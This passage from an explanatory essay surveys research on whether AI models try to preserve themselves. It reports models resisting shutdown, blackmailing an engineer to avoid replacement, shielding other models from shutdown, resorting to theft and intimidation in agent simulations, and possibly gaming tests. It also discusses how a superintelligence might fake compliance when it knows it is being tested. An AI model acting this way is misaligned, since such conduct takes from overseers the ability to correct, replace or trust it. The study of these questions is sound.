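Random answers could cause some inconsistency, but if the odds were the same in both roles, the rate could be at most 25%. Randomness might account for much of GPT-5.1-Chat's 20%, but it can't explain the 61% of its successor, GPT-5.2-Chat, or the 78% of a version of Grok 4. The researchers also asked models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. In the models with the highest rates, the answers given in the role of the installed system differed most from the outsider's verdict.

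A high rate still doesn't show that a model wants to survive. A model that treated its role as a side to argue for, as a lawyer does with any client, would have a rate of 100% without caring about its own existence. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured choices and not the motives behind them.

A low rate doesn't show good judgment either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but when the researchers used real models' names and published scores, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival. These included a version of GPT-5 that scored 69% on a set of hard science questions, compared with Claude's 83%. The chess robot had a reason to give way because the other player was better, and that reason was missing here.

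### Survival, the task, the instructions or imitation

A goal of survival could explain all of these results, but a model might also resist shutdown because it wants to complete its task, because its instructions conflict, or because it is imitating what people have written about machines in its position. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing one part of a test at a time.

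Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, blamed conflicting instructions for the resistance to shutdown in Palisade's tests. They had run a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything other than an immediate request for the next maths problem as a failure to comply. The model complied in only 7% of 1,000 trials. Compliance rose to 84% when the researchers added instructions warning the model that a shutdown might come and telling it to allow this, and to 100% when they also made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the maths problems.

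Compliance with shutdown stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. It was also 100% under the original instructions if the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted most when told it would be wiped, and should still have resisted after finishing the maths. Gemini's written reasoning also often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

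These results are strong evidence against a robust survival goal in this test, but Gemini may still have treated survival as a means to an end. Like the chess robot, it may have resisted because it couldn't finish its task while it was off, until clearer instructions outweighed that reason. In an online discussion of the results, one critic argued that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this. Nanda replied that a goal someone gives a model for one task is much less worrying than a goal it carries from task to task, because people can limit a task-specific goal with further instructions.

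One of the Palisade researchers has also said that much of the resistance is explained by something like a drive to complete the task, not a general wish to survive. The remaining disagreement is partly about how reliable clear instructions are. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that those instructions worked less well than their own. Someone giving a machine a long, unfamiliar task might not think of every instruction it needs.

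Task completion explains the results of the blackmail study less well. In one version, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models still blackmailed the engineer. Some reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well, some doubted the claims about the replacement, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a combination of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

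Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give evidence that imitation played a large part. They think Claude 4's safety training, mostly ordinary conversations, had not taught it how to behave when it could use tools and act on its own, so in the blackmail test it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character that its safety training had shaped.

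The researchers then trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If resistance came only from reasoning about how to achieve a goal, stories about well-behaved AIs should have had less effect.

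A University of California study provides more indirect evidence, finding that models sometimes act to protect other models from shutdown. Self-preservation doesn't obviously explain this. Fortune (2026) reports that the models may have been following patterns in human writing, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers. The researchers also suggested that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

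Even if a model learned to resist replacement by imitation, it could still have acquired survival as a goal. People learn many of their ambitions from others and then pursue them in new situations. If a model had only learned how stories about threatened machines go, it should resist mainly in situations that resemble those stories. If it had acquired a goal of survival, it should also look for less dramatic ways to avoid replacement, such as making itself hard to do without. The studies above test only a small range of situations, so they don't rule out either explanation.

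### Training a model not to mind

Mao proposes to remove the wish to survive instead of restraining it. Mao's indifferent agent, which values its continued operation only for what that adds to its goal, satisfies the condition

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

where s and s′ are states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running, U is the agent's utility and G is how well its goal is achieved. Such an agent could still want to survive as a means, so Mao adds a rule that it must not treat its own existence as a variable when it plans.

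Mao admits that a capable agent might get around the rule by calling its survival something else, such as "task continuity". The rule would also make planning difficult. A chess robot, for example, can't choose a good opening unless it assumes that it will be there to play the later moves.

The proposal also includes rewarding the agent for helping with its own shutdown and replacement. But this would give it a reason to prefer shutdown, so it would no longer be indifferent. It would be closer to a shutdown-seeking agent, which might manipulate people into switching it off.

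To see whether models already write as if they were indifferent, Mao collected 600 short self-descriptions, 100 from each of six models, and scored them for features such as references to the model's own future and attachment to its goals. Which model seemed more indifferent depended on the scoring method. When Mao counted particular kinds of phrase, explicit goal-attachment language appeared in none of the 300 descriptions by Claude models, 36 of the 100 by GPT-4o and 83 of the 100 by a Mistral model. When Mao compared the overall meaning of each description with two sets of reference texts, the Claude models scored slightly higher on goal attachment than GPT-4o.

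Mao also asked Claude Opus 4.7 to imagine that it would end completely in a year, with no successor. The model barely mentioned its own future, and one reply said, "I can't quite locate who loses something here." Mao acknowledges that the model may have learned such replies from Anthropic's published writing about its models' impermanence. The lack of references to the future is also unsurprising because the prompt had told the model that it had little future to write about.

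Mao then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 short passages about accepting impermanence. GPT-4o wrote them all, adapting 150 from Montaigne's essays. Afterwards, Mao asked the model to describe itself and scored the answers from 0 (close to texts about accepting an ending) to 1 (close to texts about wanting to continue). The average score for references to the future fell from 0.73 to 0.57, and the score for goal attachment from 0.95 to 0.71.

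For comparison, Mao trained another copy on 500 passages in which an AI wants to persist and grow. Its score for references to the future rose slightly, to 0.75, so training on self-descriptions does not by itself produce the whole effect. But its goal-attachment score fell to 0.82, even though the passages were full of goals. Mao concludes that this score partly measures how much of a text is about purpose in general.

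The improvement also comes partly from how it was measured. The reference texts for accepting an ending came from Montaigne, Seneca and GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o texts used the same prompt as most of the training passages. Mao trained the model to write a certain kind of text and then measured how closely its writing resembled that kind of text, so the results show that it learned the style.

Mao's results do not show that the model's motives changed. What a model writes about its own end may not predict how it would act, and Mao accepts that no analysis of its writing can distinguish real indifference from a wish to survive that training has taught it not to express. A better test would run both the trained model and the original through Palisade's shutdown tests and Migliarini's scenarios and compare how they act. Mao suggests this comparison but did not carry it out. Training might have taught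 the model to give way only in tests, but even that would be a change in what it does.

The difference between words and actions has mattered in practice for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues say that training on conversations was enough for models that people used mainly for conversation, but failed when the models began to act through tools.

### What the newest models report, and one deletion

Developers publish system cards describing a new model's abilities and safety test results. Several recent ones, including Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, cover sabotage and the model's attitude to its own situation. *Model Welfare*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes interviews in which seven Claude models rated how they felt about 18 topics. They gave the lowest ratings to retirement and to having no say in their successors. Mythos Preview regarded retirement as acceptable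 if Anthropic archived its weights instead of deleting them.

An agent that had only an instrumental reason to survive might well draw this distinction, since an archived model could work again, but so might a model that had read about people's hopes for an afterlife. The answer also differs from that of Opus 4.7, which was calm about ending completely, though the two models were answering different questions.

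Such answers are weak evidence. The commentator Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Opus 4.7 responds to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. The answers can also change with what a model has just read. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41%, but lowered this to between 15% and 35% after Anthropic showed it internal documents and a draft of its own system card.

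Results from tests of behaviour look more reassuring. The Next Web (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test that includes blackmail. However, Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. In very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also had the lowest self-preservation rates in Migliarini's study, but those rates may reflect practice with similar problems, since some of their training scenarios involved a threat of shutdown.

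There is no known case of an AI model permanently ending its own operation without anyone telling it to. The closest case comes from simulations by the company Emergence AI, in which AI agents lived together in virtual worlds for 15 days (described in Fortune by Angelo, 2026). In a world that mixed agents based on different models, one agent voted to remove both itself and its partner, Verdict reports. ThePrint adds that the agent, called Mira, had become sad about events in the world and had broken up with its partner. Its last message to its partner was "See you in the permanent archive". The other agents had drafted a rule that allowed removal by a vote, and the vote to remove Mira passed.

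The event that press reports called suicide removed Mira, a character, from a virtual world but left intact the language model that had produced the character. It also required the other agents' votes. Stories in which a break-up is followed by a farewell message are very common in human writing, so it seems more likely that Mira was imitating them than that it judged its existence a threat to its goals.

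### From these models to far more capable ones

Migliarini's results show no clear trend in self-preservation as models improve, which makes it hard to extrapolate from them to a superintelligence. Models with excellent scores on hard science questions had some of the highest and lowest rates of self-preservation. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' stated preferences generally fit together better, but this did not reliably make models more consistent about their own replacement.

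Extra reasoning did lower the rate within particular models. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 86% to 42% when it reasoned before answering, and the rate for one of OpenAI's open models fell from 70% to 38% when it was set to reason at length instead of briefly. This might be because reasoning makes a model more objective. But Migliarini and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes led models to recognize that they were in a test of self-preservation, so they might have worked out which answer the researchers wanted.

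Longer tasks could also make models more likely to resist interruption. A model working on a year-long project would have much more reason to avoid being stopped than one spending a few minutes on maths problems, which loses little by stopping. If developers reward models for completing such long projects, they may strengthen the kind of reasoning that made the chess robot resist. They could also train models to put human instructions first, as Gemini did when its instructions were clear.

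A model's behavior can also depend on the other agents around it. According to Verdict, agents based on Claude followed the rules when every agent in their world was based on Claude, but turned to theft and intimidation in a world that included agents based on other models. Testing a superintelligence alone might therefore reveal little about how it would behave among other agents.

The greatest difficulty is that a superintelligence would probably recognise a test. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a goal of survival, and that a model without this goal would accept shutdown in 95% of tests. If a model with the goal would accept shutdown in only 20% of tests, seeing the model accept it once lowers the probability that it has the goal to about 17%. But a superintelligence with the goal might see that resisting in a test would lead its makers to retrain it. If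 it therefore accepted shutdown in 95% of tests too, seeing it accept would leave the probability at 50%.

Mao suggests searching a model's internal workings for signs that it values its own continuation. This method would not rely on the model's behaviour in tests, but researchers would need to know what such a goal looks like inside a mind much more capable than any they have studied.
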